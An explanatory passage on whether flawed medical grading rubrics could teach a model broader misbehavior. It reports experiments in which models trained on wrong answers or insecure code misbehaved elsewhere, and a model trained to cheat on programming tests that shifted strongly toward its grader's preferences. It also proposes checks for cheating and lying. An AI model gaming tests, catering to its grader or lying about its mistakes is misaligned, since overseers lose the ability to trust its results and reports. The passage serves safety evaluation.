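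The researchers also mixed right and wrong answers. Misbehavior in other fields appeared once somewhere between 25 and 75 percent of the answers were wrong, depending on the field. In a model that had learned to write insecure code, about 120 examples of good code were enough to remove the misbehavior the researchers were measuring.

These models learned directly from wrong answers, whereas a flawed rubric mostly rewards true and useful content, and the policy also learns to add padding or a few false claims. OpenAI's results therefore don't show that rubric training in medicine would make a model suggest bank robbery.

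Closer evidence comes from coding, where Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on programming tests. They taught it opposite beliefs about which coding style its grader preferred, a matter unrelated to cheating. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model, Kimi K2.5, had learned cheating less thoroughly and changed much less. Højmark and colleagues also cite experiments in which training on open reward hacking increased misbehavior on unrelated prompts.

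None of these experiments used a medical rubric. The cheating models had learned to defeat tests, which is more obviously exploitative than adding a needless disclaimer, so medical training could have a much smaller effect or none. Developers could still check for one easily by giving the model the same programming tasks with flawed tests, questions about its own mistakes, and ordinary requests for legal or financial advice before and after medical training. If it cheats or lies more often afterward, the medical reward has probably taught it something that doesn't show up in its medical scores.
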